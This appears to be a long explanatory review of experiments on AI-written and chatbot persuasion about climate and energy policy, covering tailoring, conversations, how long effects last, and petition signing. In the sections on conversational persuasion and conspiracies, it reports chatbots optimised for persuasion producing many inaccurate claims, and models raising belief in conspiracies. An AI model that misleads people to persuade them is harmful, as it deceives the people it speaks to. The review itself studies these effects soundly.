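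GPT-3 wrote all of the highest-rated statements that Nisbett and Spaiser listed, but the comparison favored it. The researchers wrote the human statements themselves as examples, and also used them to prompt the model. They then picked the GPT-3 statements by hand from a larger set, and typically included two for each human one. Even if all the statements were equally good, GPT-3 would have written the highest-rated one in about two-thirds of the categories by chance. The researchers say they did not aim to compare human and AI writing systematically.

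GPT-3 also did not always keep the categories separate. One statement it wrote for "authority" was that climate change could displace millions of people and cause panic, which has little to do with respecting authority. Researchers who test themes in AI-written text therefore need to check that the text matches the theme named in the prompt.

Spaiser and Nisbett later tested AI-written moral appeals outside a survey. For eight weeks in late 2023, 156 people in Britain recorded their daily behaviour in a smartphone app, and the treatment group saw a moral appeal whenever they opened it. As the weather turned colder, reported carbon footprints rose more slowly in that group. By the end, the model predicted a difference of about 19 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a day, or 7 tonnes over a year, which seems too large an effect for a sentence in an app. The treatment group also reported more civic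 and political action, but higher emissions from driving. The control group saw no messages, so the experiment can't show whether one moral theme works better than another.

### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would vary three things independently: the side, the theme and the author. The lists of themes that Islam gave to language models can't be used for this as they stand, because the two sides share only the economy. Each side would need to make its own case on every theme, for example:

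| Side | Economy | Human health | Patriotism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-energy | Drilling jobs and affordable fuel | Dependable heating and hospital power | Less reliance on foreign fuel |
| Clean energy | Installation jobs and lower bills | Cleaner air and less asthma | Home-grown power and unspoilt national landscapes |

A language model would write messages for all six combinations of theme and side, and so would people who already support the side they are arguing for, making 12 groups of readers. Another group would read an unrelated text, and two more would read a plain argument for one of the sides, with no theme. The plain arguments are needed to tell whether a patriotic message works because of the patriotism.

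All readers would rate the same specific policy, such as allowing more oil and gas drilling on public land, from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Pro-energy messages would argue for the policy and clean-energy messages against it, and the researchers would count a shift in ratings toward the message's position as persuasion. Separate judges who had not seen the prompts would check that each message was on its intended theme.

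### Why it would need so many readers

Since a whole AI-written message typically moves readers by two to four points, a difference of one point between themes would be worth knowing about. It is also hard to detect. The number of readers needed for each theme is

readers per theme = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² × (1 − *r*²) ÷ *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the answers, *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *s* = 30, *r* = 0.9 and *d* = 1, as in the carbon tax example at the start, the experiment needs about 2,700 readers per theme, or about 8,000 for three themes.

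| Difference to detect | Readers in the 12 message groups |
|---|---|
| 4 points between two themes, averaged over sides and authors | 500 |
| 2 points between two themes, averaged over sides and authors | 2,000 |
| 1 point between two themes, averaged over sides and authors | 8,000 |
| 1 point between two themes, for one side and one kind of author | 32,000 |
| A gap between two themes that is 1 point wider for AI than for human authors | 32,000 |

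Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many readers. The numbers in the last two rows are so large because those comparisons use smaller parts of the sample. The three extra groups would add about 2,000 readers to the 8,000 if they were as large as the others, and a stricter significance threshold to allow for comparing three pairs of themes would increase the number needed by about a third.

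Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the two answers correlate at 0.9. If the correlation is 0.8, the figures nearly double, and without the first answers, the 8,000 becomes 42,000. Lindahl and colleagues compared only two introductions, with more than 12,000 people who each rated the policies once, and still had a margin of error of almost a point.

The number of texts matters too. Suppose the persuasiveness of messages on the same theme has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about the same as that of individual persuaders in the 2026 conversations. With three texts in each of the 12 groups, chance differences between the texts would add a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points to any comparison of two themes. With fifty texts per group, they would add less than 0.15. A language model can write fifty texts in minutes, but finding people to write the other half of the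 texts would take much longer.

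## Does fitting the message to the reader make it more persuasive?

Tailoring a written message to its reader has so far made it little or no more persuasive than a single good generic message, and tailoring it to the wrong reader can make it less persuasive. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI models from 2023 to 2025 and concerns issues other than energy.

A campaign can tailor a message in three ways. It can choose a theme for a group, such as loyalty for conservatives. It can give a model a list of one person's traits and have it write for that person, which is what most of these researchers mean by *microtargeting*. Or it can have a chatbot answer an objection that the person has just raised. Only the first two are possible with a static message, because answering objections takes a conversation.

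### When tailoring can pay

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different readers. The most that a campaign can gain is

gain = average effect when each group gets its own best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose two groups are the same size. Message A moves the first group by 4 points and the second by 3, while message B moves them by 3 and 3.5. Sending everyone message A produces an average shift of 3.5 points. Sending each group its own best message produces 3.75, so tailoring adds a quarter of a point. The gain is large only if the groups react very differently to the messages. If A moved only the first group and B only the second, by 4 points each, tailoring would double the average shift from 2 points to 4.

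Large differences in how groups respond to the same message seem to be rare. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite a body of research in which political messages shifted the views of people of different backgrounds by broadly similar amounts. But in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021), a climate message raised belief in climate change among people aged 18 to 24 but not among those aged 45 to 64. The opposite reactions that Lindahl and colleagues found in Europe also suggest that tailoring might help, provided that the campaign knows which crisis each reader worries about.

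### GPT-4 with and without personal data

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored and generic messages written by GPT-4 in two experiments in May 2024. One experiment had 1,862 Americans read about immigration, and the other had 1,819 read about controversial topics in schools. The message argued against the reader's view, unless the reader started out neutral. For the tailored version, GPT-4 received the reader's age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, home town, party, ideology and other details, and was told not to mention them openly.

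Most of the AI treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups. The researchers had predicted that tailored messages would be more persuasive than generic ones, but they found no clear difference on either issue. They estimate that they could have detected a gap of about 1.5 points. They could therefore have missed a 1-point gain from tailoring, which would be a quarter or more of a message's whole effect.

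Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts using software and found that the tailored messages differed from the generic ones in wording but made much the same core arguments. The experiment is therefore a clean test of personalised presentation, but a weaker test of giving each reader a different argument, which GPT-4 mostly did not do.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a larger experiment in 2023, with 8,587 Americans and four issues, one of them renewable energy. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words. Some were generic, and some were tailored to between one and nine of the reader's traits, such as age, religion and party. Others were tailored to traits the reader did not have. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved readers, compared with people who read nothing.

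| Issue | Generic | Tailored correctly | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages moved readers 1.37 points less than generic ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so this kind of tailoring is unlikely to add more than a point. Each additional trait in the prompt added an estimated 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. Even if that effect is real, going from one trait to nine would add only about 1 point.

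The renewable energy result is weak evidence about tailoring, because no message on that issue had a detectable effect. Support was already extremely high before the messages, perhaps partly because the sample leaned Democratic, so it could not rise much. Messages about a carbon tax or more drilling on public land would have been a better test.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the personal data didn't help because the best arguments may depend on the issue rather than on the reader. GPT-4 may also get a group's beliefs wrong or stereotype its members. In Islam's audit, for example, Llama addressed men as "dude" and women as "belle". The tailoring was also slight. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

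### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reached a much more favourable conclusion, and some of their evidence is about climate. ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favour of climate action, each aimed at people who care most about one of the five concerns of moral foundations theory. In one study, 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the matching speech. There was no such link for care or purity.

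In another study, 196 people rated all five speeches and said how much of $100 they would donate to each politician's campaign. For each standard deviation by which someone was more liberal, they offered about $2 more to politicians who appealed to care and fairness than to those who appealed to the other three concerns. Another 320 people each read only one speech, about either fairness or loyalty. They found it more persuasive if it matched their ideology, but the match didn't detectably change how much they would donate.

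None of these studies measured whether support for a climate policy changed. Dividing 100 points among five speeches shows which one a person likes best, but someone who was not persuaded by any of them still has to assign all the points. The donations were hypothetical, and even those showed no clear effect in the study where each person read one speech.

The comparison text matters just as much. In the climate studies, Matz and colleagues compared speeches that matched the reader with speeches written for somebody else, and had no generic speech. Leaving out a generic text can make tailoring look as if it works when it doesn't, as the NATO figures in the table show. Correctly tailored messages moved readers 4.66 points further than wrongly tailored ones, but the generic message moved them 2.75 points further than the correctly tailored ones.

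Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. Their last study included generic texts, but it tested advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. Tailoring the Rome advertisement to the reader's personality raised the amount people said they would spend by $117, while tailoring the trainers advertisement made no significant difference.

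Researchers also disagree about which traits to use. Teeny and Matz argued in a published letter that demographic traits are too simple, and that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no effect. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but not psychological profiles. They agree that GPT-4 may not have tailored its messages enough, and that other methods may work better. Settling the dispute would take an experiment that gives a model psychological profiles, compares its tailored messages with a generic one and measures support for a policy.

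Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) did match political advertisements to a psychological trait, but again measured only perceived persuasiveness. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, they had ChatGPT reword real Facebook advertisements for people high or low in openness to new experiences. About 800 people in Britain rated the versions that matched their own personality as slightly more persuasive. The researchers calculate that matching a message to personality could persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the figure does not measure changes in opinions or votes.

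The most direct evidence on climate policy favours generic messages. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (2025), Sorace, Robinson and colleagues used a British survey to find the appeal suited to most people and to train a model that predicted the best message for each individual. The mass appeal comfortably outperformed the individually targeted messages, which did not seem to build support and could even put people off and polarise them. Powdthavee and colleagues also found no detectable benefit from adding personal details to the letters from 2050.

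### Donation appeals written for the wrong reader

The cancer charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues used real money to test tailoring by both human and AI writers. The researchers sorted readers into 24 profiles by age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Each reader saw six posts side by side, three by humans and three by AI. Each set of three had a generic post, a correctly personalised one and a falsely personalised one. The false version was written for the opposite profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

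In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts did not raise donations above those for generic posts. The share of money donated was 3.8 percentage points higher with correct personalisation than with false personalisation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3). The table shows the results of the second experiment. The donation column combines human and AI authors, and persuasiveness is rated from 1 to 7.

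| Version | Share of ten-cent bonus donated per post | Rating of AI posts | Rating of human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| Correctly personalised | 13.7% | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Falsely personalised | 11.0% | 4.55 | 4.44 |

This time correct personalisation did increase donations, by about a quarter of a cent per post (p = 0.01). The AI posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain the increase. The human authors were new and wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves, which may have helped. Chance may also explain why only one experiment showed a gain.

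False personalisation lowered the ratings of AI posts by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale but did not significantly change the ratings of human posts. The first experiment had the same pattern. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profile more closely than people did, making a wrong profile more noticeable. The effect of personalisation on donations, however, did not differ detectably between AI and human posts. In the second experiment, falsely personalised posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones.

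A campaign with unreliable data about its readers therefore takes a risk by tailoring. If a correct match gains *g* points over the generic message and a wrong one loses *l*, tailoring pays only when the share of readers with correct data exceeds

*l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring messages to the wrong traits reduced persuasion by about 3 points. If correct tailoring added 1 point, more than they found, tailoring would help on average only if the data were right for over three-quarters of readers. Most errors in a real voter database are probably milder than a profile that is wrong in every respect, so the true threshold may be lower.

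### Headlines for climate sceptics

Bago and colleagues tailored the headline but not the article. A tailored headline can influence people by changing what they choose to read, even if the article is no more persuasive. Of the 2,000 American participants, 469 were sceptics, who thought that climate change was mostly natural or was not happening. The researchers had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, write headlines that were true to the article but did not contradict the beliefs of someone who denies climate change. For example, "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies".

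Participants saw either original or rewritten headlines, voted each one up or down, and bookmarked ten to read later. As well as raising sceptics' upvotes, rewriting increased their bookmarks of climate headlines by 7 percentage points, although this second increase could be due to chance when sceptics are analysed alone (p = 0.16). The preregistered test compared sceptics with people who accept human-caused climate change, and found that rewriting had more effect on sceptics for both upvotes and bookmarks.

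Everyone then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. The kind of headline made no detectable difference to the small shift in their beliefs. The benefit of a better headline is therefore a larger audience:

average effect = share of people who read the article × average shift among readers

Suppose that 5% of sceptics who see a headline open the article, and that reading it moves them by 2 points. The average shift among everyone who saw the headline is then 0.1 points. If 7% open it when the headline is tailored, the average rises to 0.14. With the original headline, the article would have to move its readers by 2.8 points to produce the same average. Judging by the evidence from GPT-4, tailoring the article's text is unlikely to add that much.

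A drawback of the method is that sceptics may feel tricked. The rewritten headline about birds, for example, no longer mentions climate change, so a sceptic may open the article without knowing what it is about. In two of four analyses, sceptics were relatively more likely to regret a bookmark if the headline had been rewritten. The researchers think this may be because the rewritten headlines led sceptics to more negative or alarming articles than they would otherwise have chosen.

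### Many versions at almost no cost

Tailoring used to be expensive because somebody had to write every version. Caffier and colleagues needed 24 times as many personalised posts as generic ones from each kind of author, because they had 24 profiles. A language model can write them all in minutes. Teeny, one of the researchers behind the climate speeches, told Kellogg Insight that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence". Even a gain of a fraction of a point may be worthwhile when an extra version costs almost nothing to write.

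Besides writing the messages, a campaign still has to obtain data about its readers, and somebody should check the text. Bago and colleagues started with rewritten headlines for 58 articles and discarded 30. Eleven of the discarded headlines had not changed sceptics' expectations of the article, and a professional fact-checker rejected the other 19 as not relevant or accurate enough. Checking a separate message for each of a million voters would take far more work than checking one message for all of them.

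Newer models may be better at tailoring than GPT-4, but few experiments have tested this in written text. In their review of studies up to May 2025, Hölbling and colleagues found only one that explicitly personalised its messages, and it involved debates rather than static text.

For now, cheap AI-written drafts may be more useful for finding one good message than for writing a different one for each reader. Bai and colleagues gained about 0.9 points from having people select the messages, though that estimate is uncertain. This is slightly more than the largest average gain from tailoring that is compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts's results, and selection requires no personal data.

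## Does a conversation with a chatbot persuade more, and does the change last?

A conversation with a chatbot usually changes opinions more than a fixed message by the same model, by about three points out of 100 in the largest test. But on climate change and wind power, conversations have not always persuaded people more than good written information. In two studies, a little over a third of the change remained after a month, but in another set of climate experiments, none remained after two weeks. Conversations have also led people to sign real petitions. In almost all the climate experiments, the chatbot argued for climate action or corrected false beliefs about it.

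### What a conversation adds to a message

The writer of a fixed message has to guess the reader's objections, which is hard on climate change because people's doubts vary so much. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation, and 1,947 described one. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worry about what climate policies would do to the economy (8%). A leaflet that answered all three would still leave the main concern of about two-thirds of these people unaddressed. A chatbot can ask each person what their concern is and spend the whole conversation on it.

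A conversation can also include more arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while the fixed messages were 200 words long. Conversations require more attention too, because the reader has to type replies.

However, typing replies lets people argue back. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a theory. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

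A participant's replies affect what the model writes next, so no two participants read the same text. An experiment on conversations therefore tests a model and its instructions, and can't easily show which argument persuaded people.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest study of the subject is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which had 76,977 British participants between December 2024 and May 2025. They rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 3-point advantage over fixed messages comes from this study. Smaller experiments, including those by Argyle and colleagues on immigration and schools, had not found such an advantage.

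Some of these conversations were about climate. GPT-4o generated about half of the candidate positions, which covered 15 policy areas. For climate change and the environment, it generated 24 positions, four on each of six topics, before the researchers removed unsuitable ones. Half leaned liberal and half conservative, so some of the chatbots probably argued against climate policies.

The main results combine all the issues, but the data are public. If the 47,417 participants in the second and third experiments were spread evenly over the 697 positions used there, about 1,600 were assigned one of those 24. That should be enough for a useful estimate of the average effect on climate issues, though not of the effect on any single policy.

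The researchers also varied how they trained and instructed the models. The table shows how four of these changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
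| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |

The accuracy figures for the third row come from the two most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's further training of the newer one. The difference is more than twice the gain expected from ten times as much computing power.

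In the second row, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and another model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which is about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model. The same method increased the effect of commercial models by only 0.63 points.

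Giving the chatbot personal data about the participant added 0.43 points on average, which fits the small gains from tailoring written messages. This doesn't measure the value of answering objections, because a chatbot without the data could still respond to whatever the person typed. The result for "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views before making its case, is a better clue. This approach was less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Conversations may therefore persuade more by supplying information than by drawing people out.

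The link between factual claims and persuasion supports that explanation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between versions of the chatbot. Among models trained by leading companies, it accounted for 75%.

The trouble is that more claims also meant more false ones. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had a worse record:

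| | Average chatbot | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim per conversation for the average chatbot and between six and seven for the most persuasive one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion did not increase. More likely, a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign could remove the false claims and lose little persuasive effect. An editor can easily do this for a leaflet before it goes out, but in a conversation the reader sees each claim as soon as the model writes it.

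### Climate sceptics and opponents of wind farms

*Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of chatbot conversations about climate, run from December 2021 to February 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In the study, 3,290 people talked to GPT-3 about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers did not steer the chatbot towards either topic, so participants had to raise it themselves.

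The quarter of participants who most doubted climate change moved 0.2 points further towards accepting it than the others did on a 1–5 scale, equivalent to 5 points on a 0–100 scale. Yet the doubters were less satisfied with the conversation and less willing to recommend the chatbot. A chatbot can evidently annoy people whose answers move towards its position, which matters if they are free to end the conversation.

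The 0.2 points may not be a real effect, because nobody answered the questions twice without a conversation in between. Chen and colleagues identified the doubters by their first answers, and some people score unusually low on a survey by chance. Those people would tend to score higher the second time even without a conversation. If answers had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and first and second answers correlated at 0.85 without a conversation, chance alone would make the lowest quarter gain about 0.2 points more than everyone else.

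Later experiments had proper control groups. Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first talked to a language model instructed to address the reservation they had described. The second talked to it about an unrelated topic. The third also had the unrelated conversation, then read a fixed text about the scientific consensus on climate change.

The conversation about people's reservations weakened those reservations, while the consensus text had no significant effect on them. Both made general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversation had a larger effect, especially on people's willingness to make sacrifices. It also worked on Republicans, though less well than on Democrats and independents.

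This comparison favoured the conversation, because the consensus text could not address every participant's reservation. Someone who accepts the science but fears for the economy learns little from reading that scientists agree. A fairer test would compare the conversation with a fixed text that a model writes after seeing the person's reservation. That would separate the benefit of addressing the reservation from that of a back-and-forth exchange.

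*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, by Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland, reports weaker results. Conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism, but the effects were modest, differed between studies and tended to fade. According to Scimex's summary, *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, ChatGPT worked best when it gave information in a natural and personalised way.

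The experiments closest to energy policy concern wind farms. In *Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms*, Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total, all of whom held anti-wind-farm beliefs. After three rounds of dialogue with ChatGPT, participants agreed less with false claims about wind farms, were less confident in their opposition and supported policy more. Fact-checking found no clear case of ChatGPT introducing misinformation, a much better record than the chatbots built to be as persuasive as possible had.

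But some of these effects faded, and the conversations did not always work better than static information. Opponents of wind farms may share a fairly short list of complaints, so a good fact sheet could answer most of them in advance. Three rounds may also be too few for a chatbot to benefit from being able to provide more information. Doudkin and colleagues likewise found that chatting about climate change and plastic was mostly no better than reading. So far, conversations have worked clearly better than written information on climate only in the experiment by Czarnek and colleagues, where the comparison text was weak.

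### Why one effect lasted a month and another did not last two weeks

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) compares how long the two climate effects lasted. It reports that about 36% of the effect found by Czarnek and colleagues remained after a month, and that the effect found by Hornsey and colleagues had disappeared after two weeks. The table also includes the large British study.

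| Experiment | Comparison group | Time until follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (GPT-4o) | No persuasive conversation | One month | 36–42% |
| Czarnek and colleagues | Unrelated conversation | One month | 35–40% |
| Hornsey and colleagues | Press release about a climate science report | Two weeks | None |

The length of the wait can't explain the difference, because more of the effect remained after the longer wait. The comparison groups may explain part of it. Suppose that a conversation raises acceptance of climate science by 5 points and a press release raises it by 3, and that both gains have shrunk to 2 points a few weeks later. An experiment that compared the conversation with reading nothing about climate would show that 40% of the effect remained (2 of 5 points), while one that compared it with the press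 release would show that none did, because the initial 2-point difference had disappeared.

Small effects are also more likely to seem to vanish. An initial effect of 2 points with a margin of error of 1.5 is statistically significant. If 36% of it remains, the second estimate will be around 0.7 points with a similar margin of error, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hornsey and colleagues found modest initial effects, so they could easily have missed a remainder of that size.

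The two teams also measured different things. Czarnek and colleagues tracked a particular reservation that each person had put into words, while Hornsey and colleagues tracked general scepticism about climate change. People may remember a good answer to their own question longer than a general case for climate science. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to use both comparison groups and both measures in one experiment, with follow-ups at two weeks and a month.

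Effects have lasted longer on other subjects. New Zealand's Science Media Centre describes an experiment on 2,190 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. A personalised conversation with a chatbot reduced their belief by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. One possible reason for the difference is that politicians and journalists keep repeating the arguments over climate policy, while people may rarely meet new arguments for a particular conspiracy theory.

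Persuasive effects seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later, so whatever survives the first few weeks may last a good deal longer. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI still had a lead of 1.5 points over human persuaders after five to ten months. If an effect lost the same proportion every day, 36% remaining after a month would mean that it halved about every 20 days and that only 0.2% was left after six months.

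The early loss matters most for a campaign. In the large British study, conversations with GPT-4o initially moved people by about 10 points, so about 4 points would remain a month later. The follow-up figures cover only conversations, so they don't show whether the advantage over a written message lasts. If the effects of written messages fade at the same rate, a 3-point advantage would shrink to little more than 1 point.

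### Do people act on what they hear?

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes. Their two preregistered experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 people in Britain. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as fluoride. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

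| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donation from own bonus | +8 pence | Not measured |

One of the eight petitions in the first experiment was "Stop banks fuelling the climate crisis", from the charity ActionAid. None of the petitions supported oil, gas or coal. Results were fairly consistent across petitions, but the estimate for each one is rough. Each petition had about 1,000 people, with only a fifth of them in the control group, so the margin of error for the effect on signing would be up to about 8 percentage points.

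These effects on behaviour are larger than those of most written climate messages. The ten most-cited climate messages and the letters from 2050 made no detectable difference to donations. However, those experiments were American, and the donations were for other causes. The control group in the petition experiments also read no appeal, so part of the gain may come from learning what the petition was about. A short written appeal might have won some of the same signatures.

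Politeness is less of a problem for signatures than for attitudes, because a signature given out of politeness still counts. But signatures may be harder to get outside a paid survey, where nobody feels obliged to finish the conversation.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more did not tend to win more petition signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in their first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in their second. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

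There were too few versions to rule out a link. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.78 for the second. The results for one strategy are more informative. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others.

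The second experiment, in which this comparison was preregistered, had a similar result. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

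An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on attitudes and behaviour differed. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. Someone who already wants banks to stop funding fossil fuels doesn't need more facts, but may need a push to sign. Someone who disagrees may become slightly less opposed and still not sign.

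The message that most increases support for a carbon tax therefore won't necessarily produce the most petition signatures or letters to politicians. Signing a petition is also easy, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues caution that the effects may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour.

### A climate adviser against a web search

A chatbot can also influence people by giving advice they have asked for. Remshard and colleagues tested this with 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change. One group discussed the impact of everyday actions with a "climate adviser", a language model given emissions data and told to personalise its answers. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, a third searched the web and a fourth did nothing. Participants started the conversations themselves and did not know that a test would follow.

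Afterwards, they ranked 14 actions by how much each reduces emissions. They also said how likely they were to take the actions feasible for them, and rated their support for nine climate policies.

| Group | Error in ranking (lower is better) | Intention to take high-impact actions | Policy support (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adviser | 4.01 | 3.56 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 84.6 |
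| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 85.6 |
| No activity | 4.26 | 3.40 | 85.3 |

The adviser's users ranked the actions more accurately than people who used the ordinary chatbot or did nothing, but their lead over the web searchers was not quite significant (p = 0.057). They scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on intentions than the web searchers. Their lead on intentions over people who did nothing just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and their lead over the ordinary chatbot's users could also be due to chance.

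Better knowledge of the actions did not explain the stronger intentions. As in the petition experiments, informing people and getting them to act seem to be partly separate tasks. However, nobody checked whether participants later carried out their intentions.

Support for climate policies hardly differed between the groups. It averaged about 85 out of 100 even in the group that did nothing, so it had little room to rise. The adviser was also meant to discuss personal actions, not argue for a policy. Someone who learns that giving up a car saves more carbon than recycling has no obvious reason to change their mind about a carbon tax.

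### Getting people to have the conversation

Outside a paid study, the biggest obstacle may be finding people who will talk to a political chatbot. Participants in the large British study could stop after two turns without losing their pay, yet their conversations lasted seven turns on average. But they had signed up for a survey and set aside the time. Schäfer and colleagues point out that there is little research on how many people use specialised climate chatbots such as ChatClimate.

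GPT-4o's conversations were 41% more persuasive than its 200-word messages, so a campaign gains from switching to conversations only if the number of people who take part is more than 71% (1 ÷ 1.41) of the number who would have read the message. For GPT-4.5, the threshold is 66%. Few campaigns could expect two-thirds of their readers to take part in a nine-minute conversation about energy policy.

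## Can models argue people away from climate action as well as towards it?

Models can probably argue people away from climate action as well as towards it, but nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing AI-written arguments for and against the same energy policy. In tests on conspiracy theories, most of the models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. When models aren't given a side to argue, whether they lean for or against climate action depends on the task.

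### Experiments that mostly push one way

Almost all the climate experiments so far have pushed people towards climate science or stronger climate policy. The main exception is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which half of the candidate climate positions leaned conservative. However, its main results combine all 707 issues.

Research on other subjects has a similar slant. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, note that much of the work on AI persuasion highlights socially beneficial uses, such as correcting misperceptions. Ethics is one likely reason, since researchers who persuade people of something false ought to correct it afterwards. This is a weaker reason not to test arguments against a carbon tax, because opposing one is an ordinary political position.

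Where evidence is missing, it would be risky to assume that messages for and against climate action persuade equally well. When support for a policy is already high, as it was for renewable energy in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, it has more room to fall than to rise. A message against renewables might have moved participants further than GPT-4's messages in favour did, unless their views were too firm to change.

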